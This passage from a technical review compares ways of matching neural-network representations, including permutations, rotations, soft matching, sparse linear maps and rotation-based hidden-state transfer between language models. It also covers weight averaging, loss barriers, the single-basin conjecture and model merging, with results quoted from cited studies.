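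| All linear maps | 9,216 adjustable numbers | 0.31 |

The first entry is log₂(96!), the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out one ordering. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 independent angles, and a dense linear map has n² weights. These counts aren't in bits, but storing each angle of a 96-dimensional rotation with only 8 bits would take 36,480 bits, about 73 times as many as the permutation needs.

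For M inputs and layers of n uncorrelated neurons, the chance correlation is about √(2 ln(n)/M) for permutations, 0.85·√(n/M) for rotations and √(n/M) for linear maps. It hardly depends on layer width for permutations, but grows with the square root of the width for the other two. With 96 inputs or fewer, the linear map would fit the unrelated layer perfectly. On new inputs, the correlation would average zero for all three. The linear map would also have about 11% more error on them than predicting each neuron's mean, because its weights would be fitted to chance patterns in the first 1,000 inputs. Allowing a broader class of maps can therefore worsen the fit on new inputs, although it cannot worsen the fit on the original data.

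In trained networks, much of the improvement over permutations comes from allowing rotations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* reports the average error as a fraction of the representation's diameter. For two copies of Pythia-160M, the error was 0.219 with the best permutation, 0.150 with a rotation and one overall scale, and 0.131 with a general linear map. For two copies of ResNet-18, the errors were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. These errors were measured on the fitting data, so they should fall as the mapping becomes more flexible, but rotation accounted for roughly four fifths of the decline in both cases. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a similar result from 2021, in which a rotation aligned the later layers of convolutional networks as accurately as a general linear map.

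*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) uses rotations by default for a related reason. Rotations remove the arbitrary choice of axes but preserve the distances between inputs, which a general linear map can change. If color accounts for 0.01% of the variance in one network and half of it in another, a linear map can scale up the weak signal until the two networks match, provided there is little noise. Whether the networks count as representing color in the same way depends on whether we care only that the information is present or also how prominent it is.

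### Soft matching for layers of unequal width

Neither a permutation nor an ordinary rotation can relate layers of different widths. Khosla and Williams designed soft matching to remove this restriction while still comparing single neurons. Suppose one layer has n neurons and the other has m. Each neuron in the first layer gets a weight of 1/n to distribute, and each neuron in the second must receive a weight of 1/m. The soft matching score is

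s = max over P of Σ P_ij r_ij,

where r_ij is the correlation between neuron i of the first layer and neuron j of the second. The entries of P may not be negative, its rows must each add up to 1/n, and its columns must each add up to 1/m. When n = m, this reduces to one-to-one matching.

The fixed totals matter because a semi-matching can make a wide layer look similar to networks that are unlike each other. In an example from Khosla and Williams, networks A and B have three neurons each, and no neuron in A resembles any neuron in B. Network C has six neurons, one copy of each neuron in A and B.

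| Comparison | Semi-matching score | Soft matching score |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0 | 0 |
| A with C | 1 | 0.5 |
| B with C | 1 | 0.5 |

Under semi-matching, A and B both appear to be the same as C, though they have nothing in common with each other. The scores would not change if the three neurons had to have different partners and C's other neurons were left unmatched. In soft matching, each neuron in A has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in C can take only 1/6. The other half of the weight has to go to an unrelated neuron, which lowers the score to 0.5.

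Soft matching is also symmetric, unlike semi-matching, which gives a score of 1 from A to C but 0.5 from C to A because half of C's neurons have no counterpart in A. The corresponding soft matching distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both very close to a third can't be far from each other. In the example, the distances are 1 from A to C, 1 from B to C and about 1.41 from A to B.

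Soft matching splits a neuron's weight but doesn't add neurons together, so it misses agreement that appears only when neurons are summed. In the earlier car example, the front-view and side-view neurons sum exactly to the general car neuron, but soft matching divides the car neuron's weight equally between them and gives a score of 0.69.

### Predicting each neuron from a few others

Li and colleagues used such a mapping for the sparse predictions described earlier. Their "mapping layer" W holds the weights with which the channels of one network predict those of the other, and it applies the same weights at every position in the image. The objective was to minimize

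‖Y − XW‖² + λ Σ |W_ij|.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and tends to set weak weights to exactly zero. For a single standardized predictor with weight a and correlation r with the target, the error plus the penalty is 1 − 2ar + a² + λ|a|. When r is positive, this is lowest at a = r − λ/2 if r exceeds λ/2, and at a = 0 otherwise. If λ is 0.4, a predictor with r = 0.6 gets a weight of 0.4, while one with r = 0.1 gets a weight of zero. Raising λ thus moves a dense mapping toward one in which each target depends on very few neurons.

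Li and colleagues measured the prediction loss at six strengths of the penalty, four of which appear here.

| Convolutional layer | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

The baseline for these losses is the loss from predicting the mean, which was probably about 0.5. Li and colleagues scaled the activations so that the whole layer's response to one image had a squared length of about 1, which means predicting the mean should give a squared error of about 1. But the heaviest penalty, which should push nearly all the weights to zero and leave only the mean, gives losses of 0.48 to 0.52. A factor of ½ in the loss would explain this. Li and colleagues trained their networks with the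 software package Caffe, whose standard squared-error loss includes that factor.

On that reading, the best mapping explains about 68% of the variance in the first layer, 33% in the second, 23% in the third, 15% in the fourth and 13% in the fifth. A weighted sum of the other network's neurons would then predict most of the variance only in the first layer.

The predictions needed few source neurons. In the first layer, a penalty of 10^−2.6 gave an average of 4.7 source neurons per target, out of a possible 96, with a loss of 0.235. In the second layer, a penalty of 10^−3 gave an average of 2.5 out of 256. If each neuron had been an arbitrary mixture of source neurons, the predictions would have required most of the layer.

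The baseline of 0.5 makes this less impressive for the second layer, where the sparse mapping explains only about 22% of the variance. A single partner with a correlation of 0.46 would explain about as much with a fitted scale, so an average of 2.5 source neurons doesn't mean that two or three neurons can reproduce a channel. In the first layer, the 4.7 neurons explain about 53%, equivalent to a single partner with a correlation of 0.73. Part of the shortfall comes from the penalty, which shrinks the weights it keeps, and refitting the selected neurons without it would show how much.

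### Why the deeper layers fitted so badly

Li and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about the third, fourth and fifth layers, where even the unpenalized mapping did poorly. They suggested that the representations might be specific to each network, or that training might have found a poor mapping.

The losses Li and colleagues reported suggest poor training. In all five layers, the mapping with a penalty of 10⁻⁴ had a lower prediction loss than the one with no penalty. This can't happen on the fitting data if both mappings are optimal, since the same weights were available to the unpenalized mapping. Overfitting could explain it on new data, but that is unlikely because each target had at most 384 weights and each image supplied at least 169 positions. Li and colleagues trained the mappings by gradient descent and reported the losses after 4,500 steps, which may have been too few.

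Their one-to-one results provide another check. A quarter of the channels in the fifth layer had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. With a fitted scale, such a partner explains at least 25% of a channel's variance. Using these scaled partners and predicting the mean for all other channels would explain at least 6% of the layer's variance, for a loss of about 0.47 or less. The unpenalized mapping could represent this solution, yet its loss was 0.484. The unpenalized problem is ordinary least squares, so it could have been solved exactly.

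Better training might not have been enough, though. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, compared copies of an AlexNet trained without labels. They fitted linear maps between the copies with ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, and scored them on held-out images. The maps predicted activations only moderately well in the intermediate layers, but the weighted sums entering the nonlinearity were close to linearly related in every layer. The linear relationship weakened after each nonlinearity and recovered in the next layer's weighted sums, a pattern the researchers call "zippering".

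For example, suppose two neurons in one network have weighted sums a and b, and a neuron in the other network has the weighted sum a − b. If a = −1 and b = −3, ReLU turns the first network's sums into (0, 0) and the second network's into 2. If a = −3 and b = −1, the first network again outputs (0, 0), but the second outputs 0. No mapping from the first network's outputs can predict the second network's output in both cases, even though the weighted sums have an exact linear relationship.

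Thobani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth, invertible function that is never exactly zero. Their zippering transform undoes the softplus, applies a linear map and reapplies the softplus. It predicted activations substantially better than linear regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses did not do much better, so the transform's predictions were probably close to the best possible. Li and colleagues' networks used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so some of their loss may be unavoidable for any mapping between the recorded activations.

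### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of neurons that span the same subspace. They count two groups, one from each network, as matching if every neuron's activation vector is close to some weighted sum of the activation vectors in the other group. The length of the difference between the two can be at most ε times the length of the neuron's vector.

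This handles one of the earlier failures well. If one network has neurons for a, b and (a + b)/√2, and the other has neurons for a, b and c, all three neurons in the first network match the neurons for a and b in the second, and only c is left out.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one, which contains all the others. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removes any neuron that the remaining neurons on the other side can't predict within the tolerance, until there are none left to remove. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain. Wang and colleagues also searched for "simple" matches, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones. Many simple matches that each pair one neuron with one other would mean that the networks agree neuron by neuron.

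Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR10 and ImageNet from different random starts. In most convolutional layers, the largest match was very small, and in the deep networks it was almost empty. Layers close to the input or output sometimes scored higher, which they attributed to the networks sharing the same input images and output labels. Even in these layers, they found few small simple matches. In one layer near the output, the simple matches had roughly 85 to 110 neurons.

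The looser mapping found less agreement than one-to-one matching had found in AlexNet, probably mainly because the tolerance set a stricter standard for a match. With ε = 0.3, a neuron counts only if the other network predicts at least 91% of its squared length. Li and colleagues used a correlation threshold of 0.5. A partner at that threshold explains 25% of a neuron's variance, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.87.

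The rule also requires prediction in both directions. Suppose one network has neurons for p and q, and the other has neurons for p + q and an unrelated signal s. The first network predicts p + q perfectly, but the second can't predict p or q separately, so the algorithm removes both. It then removes p + q as well, although it was well predicted at the start, because the neurons that predicted it are gone. The score is zero even though the networks share a signal. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor measure. Since they used activations after the ReLU, zippering could also account for some of the mismatch.

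### Rotating one language model's states into another

Rotations have worked better in language models, where researchers usually compare residual streams and no nonlinearity acts on single coordinates. In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested whether one model can use another's representation after a rotation. They gave a "recipient" model a sentence to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is", and replaced its hidden state at "Germany" with a transformed hidden state from a "donor" model at the word "France". They counted the transfer as a success if the recipient answered "Paris".

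The transformation was

ẑ = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A),

where z is the donor's state, μ_A and μ_B are the average states of donor and recipient, R is the Procrustes rotation, and s is a single number that matches the overall spread of the two sets of states. For models of different widths, R is the closest equivalent of a rotation between spaces of unequal dimension. Cheng and colleagues fitted the transformation on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall. They chose the layers to swap on a second set of facts and tested on a third, with different subjects.

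Across 20 pairs of models, from a set of 12 with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate was 41%. Inserting the recipient's own state for "France" succeeded 55% of the time, so the rotated state worked about three quarters as often as the real one. Control transformations, including random rotations, succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. Rotating a state into a third model through an intermediate one retained a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy.

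Cheng and colleagues tried six other mappings. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 20, in which each one did significantly better or worse than the rotation.

| Mapping | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after whitening | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
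| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The most flexible mappings rarely helped, probably in part because there was too little data to fit them well. The hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, has 4,096 coordinates, so a linear map fitted on fewer than 5,000 facts has nearly as many weights for each coordinate it predicts as it has examples. Another reason is that the predicted states are too short. To minimize squared error, a regression shrinks uncertain predictions toward the mean, just as the fitted scale in the one-to-one model shrinks a copied neuron, but the recipient needs a state of normal length. Rescaling the ridge predictions removed most of their disadvantage, and the rotation did worse when least squares set its scale. A mapping with lower squared error can therefore be less useful to the recipient.

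The experiment is stronger evidence of agreement than a similarity score, because the recipient has to use the transferred state. However, it covers only the recall of simple facts, at one word in a sentence. It also provides no evidence about individual neurons, since none of the mappings was a permutation and the coordinates were those of the residual stream. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the approach to vision. It finds that one rotation, fitted on words, also maps other directions between language and vision models, where they steer the outputs.

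### Flexible maps can overstate agreement

Testing on held-out data protects against overfitting, but it doesn't make the scores of different mapping classes comparable. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with synthetic data in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They generated pairs of 64-dimensional representations with a known correlation, fitted each mapping on 50,000 points and scored it on held-out points. The score was the cosine similarity between the two representations' displacements from one input to another.

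| True correlation | Score with rotation | Score with a full linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.588 |
| 0.7 | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.907 |

On average over nine settings, the rotation's score was 0.004 too low and the linear map's was 0.063 too high. The relative error was largest when the representations had little in common. At a true correlation of 0.1, the linear map's score was 50% too high.

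The linear map probably gained by shrinking the dimensions it predicted badly. Ordinary overfitting can't be the cause with 50,000 points and 64 dimensions. Suppose two representations have two dimensions each, with correlations of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A rotation that aligns the axes gives both dimensions equal weight and scores the average, 0.5. The best linear map multiplies the first dimension by 0.9 and the second by 0.1. The second then contributes little to the predicted vector, and the cosine rises to √((0.81 + 0.01)/2), or 0.64.

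The linear score of 0.64 correctly reflects how much of one network can be recovered from the other, because its square, 0.41, is exactly the share of variance that a linear map can predict. But it overstates how similar the two networks are as they stand. A study therefore shouldn't compare a linear score from one pair of networks with a rotation score from another.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, found that comparing models using flexible mappings can also identify the wrong model. They fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used each fitted model in turn to simulate new judgments, fitted all 20 models to the simulated data from scratch, and checked which one predicted held-out judgments best. This procedure identified the model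 that had generated the data more often as the amount of data grew, but its accuracy leveled off below 80%, even with millions of simulated judgments. Picking at random would have been right 5% of the time. They traced the errors mainly to changes that the linear transformation made to the models' geometry, and to differences in how many dimensions the transformed features effectively used.

### Which mappings tell networks apart

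If flexible mappings hide differences, stricter ones might be expected to distinguish layers and networks better. The evidence is divided. Thobani and colleagues judged each mapping by whether it rated the same layer in two copies of a network as similar and different layers as dissimilar. They combined the two in a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies and b is the average dissimilarity to other layers. The zippering transform scored highest. Soft matching did worse than linear regression, because it rated even corresponding layers as quite dissimilar. It also rated layer 2 as less similar to layer 3 than to layer 4. The seven-layer network was slightly better than linear regression but worse than the zippering transform, because it could also predict the wrong layers fairly well.

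Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, found the opposite ranking. They compared 35 vision models and tested how well each measure separated families with different architectures or training methods. Their main statistic, d′, is the difference between the average similarity within families and the average across families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The d′ was 3.59 for soft matching, 2.96 for rotations and 2.09 for linear maps. All three were averages over held-out data, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline.

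The choice of statistic could account for part of the disagreement. Suppose a strict mapping gives similarities of 0.3 within a group and 0.2 between groups, with a spread of 0.02, while a looser one gives 0.9 and 0.7, with a spread of 0.05. The strict mapping has the higher d′ (5 against 4) but the lower silhouette score (0.13 against 0.67, with dissimilarity as 1 minus similarity). The silhouette score is higher when members of a group look nearly identical, whereas d′ is higher when the differences between groups are consistent, however low the similarities are. But Wu and colleagues also computed silhouette scores for their models, and soft matching still scored higher than linear maps, 0.30 to 0.14.

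The two studies also asked different questions. Copies of one network differ only through chance in training, so a mapping that ignores those differences makes corresponding layers easier to identify. Different architectures may differ in the very properties that a flexible mapping ignores, such as which features get their own neuron. This would reconcile the results for artificial networks, but not fully those for the human brain. Both groups used the same collection of brain scans and again disagreed about whether strict or flexible mappings better separate visual areas, though they selected different areas and scored them differently.

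Strict mappings can recover the order of a network's layers in at least some cases. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews comparisons of image networks and notes that early layers still correspond to early layers, and late layers to late ones, under rotations, permutations and soft matching.

The direction of prediction may matter as much as the mapping class. Khosla and Williams found that linear regression from image networks to brain activity hardly distinguished between the networks, whereas soft matching told them apart. When Thobani and colleagues also predicted the networks' activations from the brain, linear regression separated the networks more clearly than soft matching had. The earlier example of the six-neuron network C shows why. A linear map from C predicts all of A, so C looks like a perfect model of A, but a linear map from A predicts only half of C's neurons, which reveals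 the extra ones.

### Choosing how strict to be

The best argument for strict comparison is that a good result is hard to get by accident. A permutation can only reorder neurons, so if it predicts held-out activations well, the two networks must have very similar neurons. In layers with ReLU, the neuron axes also affect what the network computes, and any comparison that ignores rotations discards that information. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with AlexNet's first layer, whose filters detect edges. After a random rotation, the filters hardly look like edge detectors, yet a rotation-invariant score treats the original and rotated filters as identical.

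The argument for flexible comparison is that a low score from a strict mapping can have too many causes, as the earlier examples of false mismatches show. The position of the axes does not matter for finding out what information a layer holds or for moving a representation from one model to another.

Thobani and colleagues propose a rule that draws on both arguments. Researchers would take a population of systems that ought to count as equivalent, such as copies of a network from different random starts, and find the strictest class of mappings that predicts one member from another as accurately as possible. They would then use that class for all other comparisons, in both directions. The rule makes the choice of class empirical, but it assumes that the members of the population are equivalent. If random starts lead to different features, a class wide enough to predict one copy from another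 may hide differences that matter.

For the residual stream, rotations seem close to the right class of mappings. For neurons in convolutional layers, the right class probably lies between permutations and all linear maps, since random rotation lowers their matching scores but permutations leave much unexplained. Thobani and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would allow linear mixing only within certain subspaces and account for the nonlinearity. Such a mapping could use structure like the four-neuron groups that Li and colleagues found in AlexNet's first layer.

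## Testing a matching by averaging two networks' weights

Averaging two networks' weights tests a matching more directly than a score computed from recorded activations, which doesn't show whether the paired neurons could replace each other in a working network. We reorder one network's neurons so that each takes its partner's position, average the two sets of weights, and measure how well the resulting network does the original task.

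### The barrier between two networks

Without the reordering, averaging can fail completely even if the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. In the two-unit network for f(x) = x, swapping the neurons reverses the sign of all four weights, so averaging the original with the swapped copy makes every weight zero and the output 0 for every input. If we first swap the copy's neurons back, the average is the original network.

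We can also average the two networks unequally. If θ_A and θ_B list all the weights of networks A and B, the networks on the straight line between them have weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, where λ runs from 0 to 1. For the two-unit network and its swapped copy, every weight is multiplied by 1 − 2λ, so the network computes (1 − 2λ)²x. A quarter of the way along, the output has fallen from x to x/4.

The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L on this line exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at its ends:

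barrier = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }.

On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, with squared error as the loss, the two-unit network and its copy both have a loss of 0. Their midpoint has a loss of 2.5, so the barrier is 2.5. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. Many report an error barrier instead, which uses the percentage of wrong answers in place of the loss.

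### Matching by activations and by weights

Ainsworth and colleagues matched neurons by weights and by activations. Both methods produce one permutation matrix P_l for each hidden layer l of network B. Reordering B changes the weights W_l between layers l − 1 and l to P_{l−1}ᵀ W_l P_l. In networks with residual connections, all layers that add to the same stream must share one permutation.

Activation matching is the method described earlier, which solves a separate assignment problem for each layer. Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the permutations that bring B's weights as close as possible to A's, which amounts to maximizing

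Σ ⟨W_l of A, P_{l−1}ᵀ (W_l of B) P_l⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. With a single hidden layer, this is an ordinary assignment problem. The score for a pair of neurons is the inner product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights.

With two or more hidden layers, we can no longer match each layer separately. To compare the incoming weights of two neurons in the second layer, we must already know which neurons correspond in the first, and the best match in the first layer depends on the second. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this joint problem is NP-hard, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within a fixed factor of the best. Their approximate method starts with B's existing order. It goes through the hidden layers in random order, solves the assignment problem for each while holding the others fixed,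 and repeats until no layer changes.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Network A has one input and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The incoming weights of the first layer are 1 and −1, each neuron in that layer feeds one neuron in the next with a weight of 3, and the output weights are 1 and −1. Network B is a copy of A with the two neurons in each hidden layer swapped.

| Layers of B that we swap back | Score |
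|---|---|
| Neither | −2 + 18 − 2 = 14 |
| First only | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 |
| Second only | −2 + 0 + 2 = 0 |
| Both | 2 + 18 + 2 = 22 |

The best solution swaps both layers, but the algorithm changes one layer at a time and either swap alone lowers the score, so the score stays at 14. The averaged network then outputs zero for every input, even though A and B are the same network. Activation matching would solve this case easily because it treats each layer separately.

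In larger networks, weight matching worked nearly as well as, or better than, activation matching, and it took seconds to minutes. Ainsworth and colleagues' third method adjusts the permutations by gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the lowest barriers but needed much more computation.

### The single-basin conjecture

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a network, using small random batches of examples. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that, for wide enough networks, one can reorder the neurons in most SGD solutions so that no barrier remains between any two of those solutions. After this reordering, they would all lie in a single basin, or region of low loss.

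They proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer of h neurons, but only before training. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to h^(−1/(2d+4)), where d is the number of inputs. Even with ten inputs, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many neurons.

Their experiments were indirect because they had no good way to search for permutations, and trying every ordering was feasible only up to 16 neurons. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between randomly shuffled copies of one trained network. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were very similar and changed in the same way with width and depth. In shallow networks, both rose with width up to a point and then fell, and grew quickly as layers were added.

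This is only modest support for the conjecture, since networks with unrelated neurons could also have high barriers. But the shuffled copies have exactly the same features, so they show that a high barrier doesn't imply different features. In the deeper architectures, VGG and ResNet, the search method failed to lower the barrier even between shuffled copies, although some permutation is certain to remove it.

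Better search methods soon gave the conjecture more direct support. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original. They also reported the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than normal. ResNet20 needed about 32 times its usual number of channels, and a clear barrier remained at the normal width. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%.

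For some weights constructed by hand, no permutation removes the loss barrier. The conjecture that a permutation can remove the barrier between trained networks therefore depends on which weights training tends to find, and could not hold for every set of weights that solves a task. It is also practically impossible to disprove, because a ResNet50 has about 10^55,109 equivalent orderings of its neurons and a failed search rules out very few of them.

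A wider network doesn't always have a lower barrier. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. Even after reordering the neurons, the barrier fell, rose, then fell again as width increased, a pattern called "double descent".

### Why averaged networks fade with depth

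Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced part of the remaining barrier to a loss of variance. In the first layer, the weighted sum entering an averaged neuron is the average of the weighted sums entering the two original neurons. If those two sums have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + r)/2 times the original. Jordan and colleagues report that aligned pairs typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging removes about 30% of the variance.

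The loss tends to compound from layer to layer. In averaged networks with 35 layers, the last activations were almost constant, so the network could hardly distinguish one input from another. To correct this, Jordan and colleagues rescale and shift each neuron's activations in the averaged network so that their mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those for the two matched neurons in the original networks. About 5,000 training examples are enough to measure these statistics. The table shows the accuracy of the midpoint network after neuron matching, with and without the correction.

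| Networks averaged | Matching only | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8 times as wide, BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20, 8 times as wide, LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |

The original ResNet18 networks reached 95.5% accuracy, so rescaling removed almost all of the barrier between them. The averaged ResNet50 was still about 20 percentage points below the originals, but doubling the width reduced the gap to about 13 points.

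The two ResNet20 rows also help explain Ainsworth and colleagues' success. They replaced BatchNorm, the usual normalization in ResNets, with LayerNorm, which rescales activations for every input and so probably keeps the shrinkage from compounding. BatchNorm uses fixed statistics after training, so it doesn't correct the shrinkage. An earlier group used BatchNorm with a strong alignment method and still found a barrier of 16 percentage points between ResNet18 networks.

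Averaging two networks' weights can succeed even when matched neurons have a correlation of 0.4, which is below the permutation model's break-even point of 0.5. The average of two equally variable signals with correlation r has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with each of them, which is 0.84 for r = 0.4. After rescaling, later layers therefore receive a signal that is a fair substitute for either neuron's, even though neither neuron is a good substitute for the other.

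### Low barriers without any matching

By the same formula, even the average of two uncorrelated signals has a correlation of 0.71 with each. Some networks might therefore merge without any matching, and Ito, Yamada and colleagues found that very wide ones do (*Do We Really Need Permutations?*, 2025). They averaged independently trained networks with their neurons in the original order, and again after weight matching. The table shows the average drop in accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points.

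| Network and data | Width multiplier | Original order | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Each figure comes from only three merges, and the results after matching varied by several points, so the figures are poor evidence that matching does harm. They do show that networks of this width hardly need matching. Accuracy also stayed high when Ito and colleagues randomly shuffled the neurons before averaging.

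Their explanation is that the averaged network can run both originals at once. Suppose the averaged network's first layer outputs half the sum of the activations z_A and z_B. The next layer's weights are half the sum of W_A and W_B, so, in the usual notation with the weights on the left, its weighted sums are

¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A).

The last two terms apply one network's weights to the other's activations. If these terms are close to zero and ReLU acts almost linearly on what remains, the layer outputs a quarter of the sum of the originals' activations. If this holds throughout the network, layer l outputs 1/2ˡ of the corresponding sum, and the final outputs rank the possible labels as an ensemble of the two networks would. These outputs are too small, which raises the loss but not the number of errors, so Ito and colleagues multiplied them by a constant before measuring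 the loss barrier.

The cross terms can vanish in wide networks because each weight matrix responds strongly to only a few of its many input directions. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, encourages this structure, and Ito and colleagues found that weakening the penalty removed the effect.

This kind of merging can work even when neurons in the same position don't resemble each other at all. So a low barrier after matching is evidence for the matching only if the barrier is clearly higher when the neurons are in their original order or a random order.

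*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) makes a more sensitive comparison by moving one ResNet-20's weights a tenth of the way toward another's, rather than to the midpoint. On CIFAR-10, at 16 times the standard width, this step raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points after matching and lowered it by 0.07 without matching. A step of the same size in a random direction made almost no difference. The gain is small, but it was consistent across 50 pairs of networks, so the matching captures something useful even in wide networks. At one and two times the standard width, the gain was negligible and large barriers remained after matching.

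Networks can also merge without reordering because their neurons already correspond by position. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) studies architectures that distinguish each neuron from the others, for example by setting some of its weights to random values that stay the same in every training run. If each neuron then takes the same role every time, no matching is necessary. But neurons can still take different roles between runs, even when the architecture formally rules out swapping them. For example, a neuron that doesn't receive one pixel of an image can often recover the missing value from correlated pixels, so it may still take over another neuron's role.

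### One permutation for a whole training run

If a permutation captures a real correspondence between neurons, it should also work for weights other than those used to find it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They found a permutation from the final weights and applied it to checkpoints throughout training. Without matching, the error barrier between the trained networks was about 70 percentage points. With the permutation, it was 3 to 8 points at every stage.

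The same permutation worked for related networks. Sharma and colleagues copied partly trained networks and continued training the copies on differently ordered data. When the copies were made after about the fifth pass through the data, the permutation found for the original networks also aligned the copies. It also aligned pruned networks, in which most of the weights are zero, better than a permutation computed from the pruned weights. The researchers could also transfer the pattern of deleted weights from one network to the other. After retraining, the second network matched its original accuracy with about 7% of its weights.

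These results make it unlikely that the permutation works only because of accidental features of the final weights. They also show that a search can miss a good matching. Weight matching failed when applied directly to checkpoints from before about the 80th pass through the data, but the permutation found at the end of training worked for those same checkpoints. Ainsworth and colleagues may therefore have failed to connect networks early in training because their search missed a good matching.

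But the evidence for the single-basin conjecture is weaker than it might seem. Sharma and colleagues point out that most experiments find a separate permutation for each pair of networks, whereas the original conjecture requires one ordering per network that works with all the others. They tested this by aligning networks A and B to a third network, C, and measuring the barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks got wider but stayed much higher than when they aligned A to B directly. Either no such orderings exist at these widths or the matching methods failed to find them.

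### Merging with more than permutations

Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues (*Harmony in Diversity*, 2024) merge networks with canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to align features that the two networks spread over different numbers of neurons. CCA finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. These pairs define a linear map T from B's neurons to A's. The researchers apply T to the weights entering a layer of B, undo it in the weights of the next layer, and average the resulting weights with A's.

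Unlike a permutation, T can change what network B computes. Horoi and colleagues accept this drawback, and report that their merged networks still outperformed those from earlier methods on several architectures and datasets, and lost less accuracy as more networks were merged. This supports the idea that networks share features across groups of neurons, although the better results could also come from T having far more adjustable numbers than a permutation.

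ZipIt, a 2024 method by Stoica and colleagues for combining networks trained on different tasks, also relaxes the matching, by pairing features within a network as well as between networks. In the earlier three-neuron example, such a method could merge the near-duplicates A1 and A2 instead of giving A2 a meaningless match.

Transformers allow some transformations looser than permutations that still leave the function exactly unchanged. Theus and colleagues reorder the feed-forward neurons and attention heads, and rotate the residual stream after rewriting its normalization steps. Their "learned" matching starts from weight matching and adjusts these transformations to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two originals. The table gives loss barriers for small vision transformers and small GPT-2-style language models, each trained from different random starts.

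| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

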